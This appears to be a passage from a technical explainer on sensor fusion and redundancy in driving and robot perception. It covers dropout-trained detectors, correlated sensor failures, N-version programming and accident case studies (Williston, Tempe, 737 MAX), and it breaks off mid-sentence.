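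The detector in *MambaFusion* was trained with a dropout rate of 15%. It scored 74.9 mAP with all sensors working, about 64 without cameras (85.2% of the intact score) and about 50 without lidar (67.3%). The score without lidar is surprisingly high, since the paper lists 41.7 for BEVFormer, the camera-only detector on which it based its camera encoder. The *MambaFusion* detector also combines eight consecutive frames and refines its results in several further steps. The paper credits dropout for the robustness but includes no version trained without it, so how much dropout contributed is unknown.

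Dropout can also do harm, as Zhang and colleagues found when they applied the usual mix to the standard BEVFusion detector. The table gives mAP on nuScenes. In the last column, a random half of the objects return no lidar points, like the black car in the rain.

| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras | Half of objects missing from lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 | 34.3 |
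| BEVFusion with dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 | 22.5 |
| UniBEV | 63.2 | 33.5 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 | 67.1 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 | 59.9 |

Dropout raised BEVFusion's score by 12.1 points without lidar but lowered it by 10.8 points with both sensors working, and also lowered it without cameras. CMT, trained with the same mix, has no such losses, probably because its design suits dropout better. CMT looks up features for each candidate object from whatever the sensors supply, so a missing sensor leaves fewer features to look up. BEVFusion stacks two maps and passes the stack through fixed layers, which must handle three quite different kinds of input.

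The last column matters most for safety, because a hazard that is invisible to one sensor is more common than a dead sensor. BEVFusion lost about half its score, while CMT kept 93% of its score and MEFormer 95%. If CMT had handled the affected objects only as well as it does without lidar, it would have scored about 54. It scored 64.8, perhaps because the lidar still measured the road and the other objects nearby. The usual training mix removes whole sensors, never just the lidar points of a single object, so the benefit seems to extend to a fault absent from training.

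### A path that never needs lidar

Grace-BEV is an addition to existing fused detectors that gives them a camera-only path to fall back on. It turns the camera images into an overhead map in two ways. One uses lidar measurements to place the image features at the right distance, and the other works from the images alone. A small network called the router takes averages and maximums of the lidar features and outputs a number α between 0 and 1. The detector then computes

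image map = α × lidar-guided map + (1 − α) × camera-only map

Next, a gate multiplies every value in this image map and in the lidar map by another learned number between 0 and 1. If the lidar features turn into noise, the gate can reduce them before they reach the layers that locate objects.

Training has three phases:

1. The camera-only path starts from a pretrained camera detector and trains without lidar.
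2. The encoders stay frozen while the router and gate train on the usual dropout mix.
3. Everything trains together on the same mix, with much smaller steps.

Training in this order keeps the detector from relying on the lidar before the camera path works. When Zhang and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the detector scored 4.8 without lidar. When they kept the phases but started the camera path from scratch, it scored 17.6. The version trained all at once also scored only 41.6 with both sensors working, which suggests that it needed a longer training schedule, so the comparison may exaggerate how much the order matters.

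Zhang and colleagues added Grace-BEV to three detectors that had each scored 0.0 without lidar. The detectors then scored between 32.8 and 34.7 without lidar, and their scores with both sensors rose slightly, to between 68.3 and 69.3. Grace-BEV adds only 1.2 million parameters to detectors that have at least 40 million, and only 0.05 milliseconds per frame on the detector the researchers timed.

Nearly all of the recovery comes from the camera-only path. When the team forced α to 0, so that the image map came from that path alone, the score without lidar was 31.6, compared with 32.8 with the router. When lidar was lost, the router lowered α only from 0.81 to about 0.49, so almost half of the image map still came from the path that needs lidar.

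Without lidar, the best of the three detectors keeps only half of its intact score. This is about the most that a detector built for cameras alone can score, based on the 32.6 that the team's camera-only detector achieved. Better fusion is therefore unlikely to recover the lost half, though a better camera network might.

The nuScenes mAP penalises detections that are too far out of position as well as missed objects, and cameras judge distance poorly, so a car with half the mAP doesn't necessarily miss half of the pedestrians. But braking for a pedestrian at the wrong distance is also dangerous. An mAP of 34.7, unlike 0.0, gives the car some detections to steer by while it slows down and pulls over. The car shouldn't continue at motorway speed, but Grace-BEV doesn't include a way to slow it down.

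The fallback also needs working cameras. Grace-BEV raised scores by 1 to 7 points in all 25 simulated weather conditions, but it still scored only about 2.5 in the heaviest snow, which degrades both sensors.

### Sharing one path or training two

SB-BEVFusion, by Essl and colleagues, averages the two sensors' maps when both sensors work and passes the remaining map on unchanged when one is missing. The layers after this merge are the same for every combination of sensors, so there is no separate fallback path. Every training scene appears three times, once with both sensors and once with each alone.

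This raised BEVFusion's score with lidar alone from 56.4 to 64.5 without lowering its mAP with both sensors. With cameras alone it scored 20.0, well below Grace-BEV's 32.8. One likely reason is that the team froze the encoders, so if the camera encoder was undertrained at the start, it couldn't improve.

A weakness of the design is that the software can skip the average only if it detects that a sensor is missing. A camera with mud on its lens still delivers images, which get half the weight.

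SiMO, by Wen and colleagues, avoids competition between the sensors by training them separately. It trains each encoder alone and then freezes it. A small network called an aligner learns to convert the lidar features into a form that the detection layers can use. With those layers frozen, a second aligner learns to make the camera features fit them too. The fusion module then trains on both channels, and a final round randomly drops one of them half the time. The module adds the two sets of features, so the detection layers receive input in the same form whether one sensor contributes or both do.

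In simulation, under the stricter 70% overlap requirement, SiMO scored 94.6 with both sensors, 94.1 with lidar alone and 44.8 with cameras alone. BEVFusion, which the SiMO team also trained with random sensor dropping, scored 81.1, 71.8 and 0 in the same three conditions. A separate camera-only detector with the same encoder scored 39.1, so being part of a fused system did not make SiMO's camera path less accurate.

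SiMO needed both separate training and sensor dropping. It scored zero on cameras alone when it used separate training without dropping. When it used joint training with dropping, it scored 11 with both sensors and zero with either one alone.

With all sensors working, SiMO did slightly worse than the best lidar-only detector in the study, which scored 96.2, so in this simulation the cameras were useful only as a backup. Wen and colleagues add that training in stages takes longer, and that merging by simple addition may make the system more sensitive to strong sensor noise because it lacks the smoothing that other methods provide.

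### Slowing down the faster learner

MILES, by Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, changes the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and leaves the inputs unchanged. After each pass through the training data, it calculates each channel's conditional utilisation rate, which is how much that channel adds to the network's accuracy. If the two channels' utilisation rates differ by more than a set threshold, it reduces the learning rate of the more heavily used channel for the next pass, typically by half. It also gives each encoder its own loss, so an encoder can keep learning when the combined answer is already right.

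On LUMA, a set of pictures paired with spoken labels, the picture encoder was 29.8% accurate after ordinary joint training. MILES raised that to 75.1%, close to the 79.1% of a network trained on pictures alone. The whole network's accuracy rose from 98.2% to 99.7%.

The extra losses contributed more to the gain than the slowdown did. With the slowdown switched off but the extra losses kept, the picture encoder reached 57.7%, achieving over 60% of the total gain. Too strong a slowdown reduced the accuracy of the whole network, which fell to 86.7% when MILES cut the dominant channel's learning rate to a hundredth, even though the picture encoder improved to 79.0%.

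Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout tested MILES on classifying emotions, digits, objects and film genres, not on detecting hazards. They also measured each encoder through its own output, without blanking a channel of the combined network. Training a car's encoders this way would produce a good camera encoder, but the layers after the merge might still fail when the lidar is blank. The car would need either dropout as well or a switch to the camera encoder's own output.

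### Weighting sensors by estimated reliability

Dropout and fallback paths prepare a network for a missing sensor. A sensor that delivers bad data needs different handling, because using it can be worse than leaving it out, as in the snow tests. Several designs therefore estimate each sensor's current reliability and weight it accordingly.

MambaFusion does this separately for each cell of its overhead map. Besides its features, C for the camera and L for the lidar, each channel produces an estimated variance σ². The detector combines them as

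[g × C/σ_C² + (1 − g) × L/σ_L²] ÷ [g/σ_C² + (1 − g)/σ_L²]

where g is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on conditions such as the number of lidar points in the cell and its distance from the car. With g at 0.5, this is the same weighted average that describes how people combine sight and touch. MambaFusion's lead over BEVFusion grew from 1.5 points within 20 metres to 5.5 points beyond 30 metres, where lidar points become sparse. Adaptive weighting would produce that pattern, although other parts of the detector could also contribute.

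*UP-Fuse* (2026) weights image features by their estimated uncertainty before merging them with lidar. With both sensors, it scored 80.7 out of 100 on panoptic quality, a measure of how well it labels lidar points. A lidar-only version scored 74.9, so the cameras added 5.8 points. According to *Perception Beyond the Visible*, sensor failures lowered UP-Fuse's score by only 1.2 points, while a strong earlier method lost about 5. A 5-point loss would cancel most of what the cameras add. UP-Fuse mainly protects good lidar data from bad images rather than replacing a lidar that has failed.

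A reliability estimate can be wrong, because it comes from a trained network. MambaFusion's training data has no labels for how reliable each sensor was, so the network learns whatever variances help it detect objects in the training scenes, with a mild penalty for values far from 1. These variances may not match the sensor's real errors, especially in conditions that the training didn't include. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe Grace-BEV's α as a mixing coefficient, not a calibrated measure of the lidar's reliability.

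Some faults also leave the data looking normal, as the tilted lidar did in the Apollo tests. MambaFusion has a separate module that learns to correct small misalignments. In a test with the cameras turned by 1° and shifted by 10 centimetres, the module reduced the drop in the nuScenes detection score from 5.3 points to 3.2.

The weights are relative, so they don't show whether the combined result is any good. If snow raises both variances from 1 to 100, each sensor still gets half the weight, as on a clear day. MambaFusion scored lower than an earlier detector, RoboFusion, in simulated snow (65.2 against 67.1), although it scored 5 points higher in clear conditions. The paper attributes this to snow degrading both sensors at once.

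Judging a sensor's reliability by how much it disagrees with the others can discard the one correct reading, for example when only the radar detects an overturned lorry. Judging it by signal quality can also fail, since a sharp photograph of a steel pan would pass any test of image quality without showing whether the pan is hot. The weight given to each sensor has to depend on what the system is trying to detect as well as on the sensor's condition.

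### Adding a sensor to a trained robot

The kitchen robot with only a colour camera needs a heat sensor, and most vision-language-action models have no input for one. The direct solution is to retrain the model with heat images. In *ThermoAct*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2026) did this with a robot arm and a pretrained model, π0. They converted each heat image into an ordinary colour picture, with dark purple for cold and yellowish white for hot, so the model's existing image encoder could process it. They fine-tuned the model on 50 demonstrations per task. A separate vision-language model split each instruction into short steps such as "pick up the warm water".

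On five steps that depended on temperature, the robot succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 42% for a version with only colour cameras. The largest gain was in switching off a hot hair straightener, which rose from 3 successes in 10 trials to 9. Each step had only 10 trials, so the individual results are rough, but a 40-point difference over 50 trials is unlikely to be chance.

The heat camera replaced the robot's external colour camera, leaving only the colour camera on its wrist. Son and colleagues noticed that the arm then had trouble judging height, and sometimes hovered above low objects without grasping them. Still, over the ten steps that didn't depend on temperature, the success rate was 73% with the heat camera and 76% without it, a difference well within chance. A robot with room for another camera could avoid the trade-off.

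Converting temperatures to colours may hide differences between hot objects. ThermoAct's colour scale runs from 20 °C to 35 °C, which suits cups of warm water. Anything hotter presumably gets the brightest colour, so a pan at 50 °C would look the same as one at 180 °C. A wider scale would separate the two pans but make small temperature differences harder to distinguish.

The alternative is to leave the model as it is and change the image it receives. *Seeing the Invisible* (Son and Zhang, 2026) adds a module called PG-VP to a robot that follows directions in everyday language through a building and already avoids visible obstacles. PG-VP uses a heat or radiation sensor to determine whether a hazard is to the left or right, then draws a grey, concrete-like wall on that side of the camera image. The wall grows over four frames until it covers 60% of the image's width, then shrinks over the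 next four. The navigation model steers around the drawn wall as it would around a real one. When PG-VP detects no hazard, it leaves the image unchanged, so the robot behaves as it did before.

Son and Zhang first tested the drawn wall in two simulated navigation benchmarks, without any hazard sensor. The robot steered as intended in 84.9% and 83.2% of runs. The share of runs that reached their goal fell by 6.8 and 7.9 percentage points, from about 69% in each benchmark. With a wider wall, the robot steered as intended slightly more often but also got lost more often.

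So in about one run in six, the robot didn't steer away as intended even though the wall was on the correct side. The drawn wall influences the model but, unlike a safety filter, doesn't block dangerous movements. The module also has to choose the correct side for the wall. For radiation, the sensor measures only the level at the robot's position, so the module has to infer the direction from how the level changes as the robot moves. It was right in 12 of 14 short test runs with a real robot (85.7%). If the two kinds of error are independent, the robot would steer correctly about 73% of the time.

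The team also tested the whole system on a four-legged robot with real sources. The table compares the robot's path with and without PG-VP in each scenario.

| Source | Measure | Without PG-VP | With PG-VP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat gun | closest distance | 1.06 m | 1.53 m |
| Room heater | closest distance | 0.79 m | 1.54 m |
| Uranium rods, exploring | peak radiation counts per second | 93 | 46 |
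| Uranium rods behind a box | peak radiation counts per second | 149 | 137 |

The robot reached its goal every time. In the last scenario, a box shielded the detector from the rods until the robot was close, so the wall appeared only after the radiation had surged. Son and Zhang report an average improvement of 32.59% for radiation, based on the worst tenth of each path, but this averages a 52% reduction in the open with a reduction of only 13% behind the box. The four scenarios show that the method can work, but they are too few to estimate how often it would.

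The two approaches suit different jobs. PG-VP needs no new demonstrations and leaves the trained model unchanged, but it can only signal that one side is blocked, so it couldn't help the kitchen robot choose between two pans. ThermoAct's robot can use temperature to decide what to pick up, but this requires new training data for every task.

Both work only if someone has foreseen the hazard, fitted a sensor for it, and either written a suitable rule or collected suitable examples. PG-VP's heat rule detects a hazard only if the hottest point at the far left or far right is at least 30 degrees hotter than everywhere else in view, so a hot object straight ahead produces no wall. A gas leak wouldn't produce one either, because the robot has no gas sensor. Son and Zhang suggest gas detection as a possible extension, which would require another sensor and rule.

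## How much does a second sensor lower the chance of a miss?

A second sensor can make misses a thousand times rarer or hardly reduce them at all, depending on how often both sensors miss the same hazard. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 hazard in 1,000, and the car responds if either of them detects it. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, the chance that both miss the same hazard is

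0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both. Both sensors then miss a hazard for a shared reason with probability 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 50 times in a million hazards. The remaining misses coincide by chance with probability 0.00095², which adds about 1 more, for a total of about 51. The second sensor still prevents about 95% of the misses, but the pair misses about 51 times as many hazards as it would if the sensors' misses were independent.

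Improving each sensor separately barely reduces the remaining misses. If engineers halve the misses that affect only one sensor, the total miss rate falls from 50.9 to 50.2 in a million. If they instead halve the misses from common causes, it falls to about 26 in a million.

### Either, both or a majority

These figures assume that one report is enough to trigger a response. The table compares that rule with two others, assuming that each sensor raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 harmless scenes. In the columns marked "5% shared", 5% of each sensor's errors occur in all the sensors at once.

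| Rule | Misses per million hazards, independent | Misses, 5% shared | False alarms per million harmless scenes, independent | False alarms, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 1 | 51 | 1,999 | 1,949 |
| Both of two | 1,999 | 1,949 | 1 | 51 |
| At least two of three | 3 | 53 | 3 | 53 |

Acting when either sensor reports a hazard roughly doubles false alarms, while waiting for both roughly doubles misses. Because harmless scenes are far more common than hazards, the extra false alarms can greatly outnumber the misses prevented. If 1 scene in 10,000 contains a hazard, acting on either report adds about 10,000 false alarms for every miss it prevents. That may be acceptable for a slow robot that only pauses, but not for a car that brakes hard on a motorway. A car could instead slow gently when one sensor reports a hazard and brake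 hard only when both do.

A majority vote among three sensors reduces both kinds of error. If the sensors' errors are independent, any given pair will miss the same hazard one time in a million. There are three possible pairs, so the vote misses about three hazards in a million.

Voting only works if most of the sensors can detect the hazard. Suppose the kitchen robot has two colour cameras and a heat camera. The colour cameras outvote the heat camera on every hot steel pan, so the robot does no better than with colour alone. Replacing one colour camera with a lidar doesn't help, because lidar doesn't measure temperature either. If only one sensor can detect a hazard, the robot needs the "either" rule or the likelihood ratios from the first section, which give no weight to a sensor that has no information about it.

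### Where shared causes come from

Weather can make sensors fail together even if it never disables them completely. Suppose that 1% of driving takes place in fog, where the camera and the lidar each miss 1 hazard in 20, and that each misses 1 in 2,000 the rest of the time. Each sensor's overall miss rate is still about 1 in 1,000. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, the joint miss rate is

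0.01 × (1/20)² + 0.99 × (1/2,000)² ≈ 0.000025

or 25 in a million, and 99% of those joint misses happen in fog. Pairing the camera with a radar would help more than pairing it with a lidar, because radar waves pass through fog.

Other shared causes lie in the software and how engineers build it. If both networks learn from drives recorded in the same sunny city, neither learns what a snow-covered pedestrian looks like. Labels can also pass one sensor's blind spot to another. If people use lidar points to draw the training boxes, they may leave out a black car that returns no points, and the camera network then learns to treat such cars as background.

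The sensors also rely on synchronized clocks and shared equipment. If the camera's and lidar's clocks differ by a tenth of a second, the position of an object approaching at 30 metres per second will differ by 3 metres between the two readings, and the software may fail to match them. If both sensors depend on the same computer or power supply, its failure can stop both at once. A failure during 1 hazard in 100,000 adds 10 misses per million hazards, ten times as many as two independent sensors would both miss by chance.

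### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same question when they proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The method's predicted reliability depended on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

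Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar points whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted program.

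Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests. Eight programs failed at once in two of the tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the rounding the program had to use. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero. The programs shared these faults because parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Students at the two universities made many of the same mistakes.

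Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than calculations that assume independent failures predict, not that it is useless. They also warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Their programs were short, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They gave the same specification to agents from several companies, working in three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. These programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

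Majority voting among three programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Most of the gain came from outvoting unusual mistakes, since the worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio only 419. But voting could not correct a mistake that two members of the trio shared. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes different. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from most of the companies, so hiring different suppliers would not have prevented it.

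### Separately trained networks

Neural networks that do the same job also tend to make the same mistakes. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured this with the correlation ρ between two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If each network has a small miss rate p, the joint miss rate is about

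ρp + p²

A correlation of 0.05 gives the 51 in a million from the opening example.

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects. When both networks in a pair were trained on the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74. Giving them different architectures or starting weights barely changed it, but training them on separate images lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66. On the images where the two networks were most confident, their errors coincided almost perfectly, so agreement between them gave little protection against a confident mistake. Ambiguous or wrong labels in the test data could explain part of this overlap.

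The team also penalised networks during training for making the same mistakes as each other. A mild penalty raised the pair's joint accuracy by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but mostly by making the networks worse. Their average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

The correlation was lower, about 0.25 on average, when five networks each received a 3D digit from a different angle. This was the closest the experiment came to using different sensors. If real detectors had the same correlations and each missed 1 in 1,000 hazards, adding a second network that received the same images (ρ = 0.6) would leave about 600 misses per million hazards, and adding one with a different view would leave about 250.

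These numbers should not be applied directly to cars. The networks in the experiment were wrong on roughly 10% to 35% of images, and much rarer errors may be correlated differently. A camera and a radar also differ far more than two views of a digit do.

### How much test driving would prove it?

Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, worked out how much driving it takes to show that a car's perception is reliable. Their example target was fewer than one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours. The method begins with almost no assumption about a sensor's error rate and updates it with the number of errors in a test drive. After x errors in t hours, the best estimate of the rate is

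(x + 0.5) ÷ t

and the method also gives the probability that the true rate is below the target. For one sensor to reach a 95% probability, it must complete 19.2 million hours without a single such error. A hundred cars driving day and night would need about 22 years.

With three independent sensors and majority voting, 40 hours would be enough. Each sensor could make an error every 20 hours, because two sensors would hardly ever be wrong in the same measurement cycle, which lasts a twentieth of a second in the example. If errors within the same second counted as simultaneous, the same formula would still give only about 175 hours.

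The reduction in required driving depends almost entirely on the sensors erring independently. When errors are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that one sensor errs given that another has. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the required driving rises from 40 hours to about 5,900 hours. If the sensors always fail together, it returns to 19.2 million hours.

A 40-hour test drive would also include too little snow to test whether snow makes the sensors fail together. Berk and colleagues want the drive to match the local weather, and in their example it snows 5% of the time, so only two of the 40 hours would be in snow.

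Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation between the sensors' failures is low takes about as much data as directly testing the whole system without any redundancy. The same difficulty applies to ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, written at NASA, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures when the required reliability is extremely high.

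Engineers also need to know what was really on the road to count a sensor's errors, and finding out takes work. A later paper from Berk's team, *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), proposes estimating error rates from the sensors' disagreements. If two of three sensors report an object and the third doesn't, the third has probably missed it. A statistical model can combine many such patterns from ordinary cars to estimate each sensor's misses and false alarms without anyone labelling the data.

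Three sensors that all miss the same pedestrian produce the same pattern as an empty road. The model can infer such cases only from its assumptions about how the sensors' errors depend on each other, and Berk and colleagues say that its estimates are correct only if those assumptions are adequate. They expect sensors that work on different physical principles to have only weakly related errors, but in 2018 they listed measuring this as future work. Published measurements of error correlation between real cameras, radars and lidars still seem to be scarce.

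The amount of driving required also depends on which errors count. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores a missed object by how hard the car would later have to brake or swerve to avoid it, and a phantom object by how much it slows the car. On two public collections of driving scenes, 65% to 93% of errors scored below the paper's thresholds. Ignoring those would lower the counted error rate by a factor of 3 to 14, but the paper offers the scores for screening errors, not as proof of safety.

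### Two systems that can each drive alone

In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) proposes building two complete perception systems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each must be good enough to drive the car without the other. Weast worked for Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye, which sells systems of this kind.

The proposal's target is 10 million hours of driving between perception failures that could cause a crash. Weast calculates that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together once in 100 million hours if their failures are independent. A fleet of 100 cars could test each system to the 10,000-hour level in a few months.

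Requiring the camera system to be able to drive the car alone is a strength, because it rules out the dependence on lidar that most fused detectors showed in the earlier tests. Engineers who test the camera system by itself would find any weakness before the car went on sale.

A second sensor helps much less when some failures have a shared cause. If 5% do, both systems fail together once in 200,000 hours, instead of the once in 100 million expected if failures were independent. That is still four times better than the one injury crash in 50,000 hours that Weast gives for human drivers, but 50 times short of the target of one in 10 million hours. To meet the target, no more than 1 failure in 1,000 could be shared. Showing that by driving would take Berk's 19.2 million hours, which is more than a few months of testing can provide.

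Weast also says little about what happens when the systems disagree. If one reports that it has failed, the other can take over, although the second system can't handle every junction alone because it can't read traffic lights. But a system that misses a pedestrian usually reports a clear road, so the car has to choose between two conflicting results, neither of which signals a fault. Acting whenever either system gives a warning protects the pedestrian but roughly doubles the number of false alarms. Weast regards false alarms mainly as a matter of comfort, as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance, but drivers often follow too closely.

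### Williston: a camera, a radar and no braking

On 7 May 2016, a lorry turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S. The car passed under the trailer, and its driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, the car was on Autopilot with its speed set to 74 mph, on a dry road in clear weather, with the sun high behind it.

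The car, a Tesla built before the company moved to cameras alone, had both a camera and a forward radar. Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007*, a report for NHTSA, states that the automatic braking system still gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver took no action either. NHTSA's reconstruction found that the trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, or about 230 metres at that speed.

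Tesla said its system had not distinguished the white trailer from the bright sky. Elon Musk added that the radar ignored objects that looked like overhead signs, to avoid false braking. If both explanations are right, the two sensors missed the same trailer for different reasons. Its pale color made it hard for the camera to detect, and its height and the open space underneath made the radar software likely to filter it out. Multiplying the sensors' average miss rates would then have greatly underestimated the chance that both would miss it.

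The rule for combining the sensors probably mattered too. In September 2016 Tesla announced that radar would be able to trigger braking without the camera's confirmation, which implies that the earlier software generally required both sensors to detect a hazard. Under that rule, the car would not brake automatically if the camera missed the hazard, even if the radar detected it.

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 (NHTSA, *Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017) without finding a defect. It noted that manufacturers had not designed the automatic braking of that period to work reliably when another vehicle crosses the car's path. Better sensors might therefore have made no difference unless Tesla had also changed how the software used their readings.

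### Tempe: detected but not recognised

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a lidar, eight radars and ten cameras. It also had more than enough distance to stop. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away.

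The software then changed its classification several times, between a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never settled on a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a marked crossing. Each time the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it repeatedly treated someone walking steadily into the car's lane as stationary or as moving along another lane.

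The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, took the wheel a fraction of a second before the crash. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety practices.

More sensors would probably not have saved Herzberg, because the same tracking and prediction software processed all the readings. When every step must work, the failure rates of the steps add up. If the sensors together miss 1 hazard in a million but the prediction software mishandles 1 in 1,000, the car still fails on about 1 hazard in 1,000.

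The car did have a second decision system, the automatic braking fitted by its manufacturer, Volvo, but Uber switched this off during automated driving. It did so partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and partly because the brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. To use both systems, Uber would have had to separate the radar frequencies and decide which system's commands took priority. The simple arithmetic for independent subsystems leaves out work like this.

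### The 737 MAX: two sensors fitted, one used

The Boeing 737 MAX has a small vane on each side of its nose to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the measured angle was too large. MCAS was a programmed rule with no machine learning, and it used only one of the two vanes on any given flight.

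In October 2018, the left vane on a Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high, according to the 2019 report by Indonesia's transport safety committee. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019, the left vane on an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft failed soon after take-off and read about 75 degrees, while the right one read about 15. The two crashes killed 346 people.

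MCAS raised a false alarm about a stall, rather than missing a hazard, and then took a dangerous action in response. The second vane was working on both flights, but it provided no redundancy because MCAS did not read it.

Boeing's revised software compares the two angle-of-attack vanes and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also allows only one nose-down command each time the angle becomes too high, and limits that command so that the pilots can overcome it. Requiring the vanes to agree roughly doubles the chance that a faulty vane will disable MCAS when it is needed. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS. A driverless car that switched off its obstacle detection whenever two sensors disagreed would need some other way to stop safely.

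Comparing two readings can reveal a fault but can't show which one is wrong. With a third, the system can go with the majority, but the majority can also be wrong. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at similar angles as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao. The flight computers used the two readings that agreed and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent.

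## Can a system, or the person supervising it, notice that a sensor has gone blind?

The Airbus's frozen sensors appeared to be working because their readings matched. A blinded camera can be just as hard to recognise, because thick fog and an empty road can both lead a detector to report nothing.

How reassuring an empty report is depends on the detector's miss rate at that moment. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an obstacle ahead and the detector never raises a false alarm. If its miss rate is m, the chance of an obstacle after no detection is

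0.05m ÷ (0.05m + 0.95)

Suppose an obstacle is present 5% of the time. In clear air, where the detector misses 1% of obstacles, the chance that one is present when the detector reports none is about 0.05%. In fog, where it misses 60%, that chance is about 3%, nearly 60 times as high. If the detector misses every obstacle, the chance stays at 5%.

A car that can't detect fog has to use one miss rate for all conditions. If 1% of its driving is in fog, its average miss rate is about 1.6%, which implies a 0.08% chance that an obstacle is present when the sensor detects nothing. This estimate is close to correct on most days but nearly 40 times too low in fog.

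In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) adjusted a camera detector's confidence threshold so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects on average. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept misses just under 20%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, and getting back to 20% meant accepting 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far too many for a car to act on.

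Separate thresholds also require the car to determine the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate it from the camera images, but their estimators could not distinguish fog from other conditions.

### Checking the image

The simplest monitors measure the image itself. *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026), a navigation system for robots, estimates how much of the scene's light gets through smoke or dust. In a clear photograph, most small patches contain a pixel that is almost black in at least one colour, and smoke brightens those pixels. When the estimated average share of light getting through falls below a threshold, the robot should give the camera less weight or ignore it, and rely on the speed measured by its radar. White walls and snowfields also have few dark pixels, so this kind of check can mistake them for smoke.

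Another method compares the current image with earlier clean ones. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) presents such a check for fixed surveillance cameras. The check looks for a sudden loss of texture or a jump in brightness. It never adds a suspicious frame to its clean reference, because otherwise a lens that stayed covered would soon count as normal.

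In one set of artificial tests, the check caught 92.5% of the faults and raised false alarms in 2.5% of the harmless sequences. On real video, it detected 66.7% of the kinds of covered lenses it was designed for, but only 1.6% of other covered lenses. It raised no alarms in about nine hours of fault-free video, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to one false alarm every three hours. A car would need a different version because the scene in front of it changes all the time, while mud on its lens stays in the same part of the image.

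A third approach trains a network to recognise damaged images. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, used driving photographs with twelve kinds of simulated damage, including fog, glare, motion blur and a covered lens. The network estimates the severity s of each kind from 0 to 1. The camera's health score is the product of twelve terms of the form

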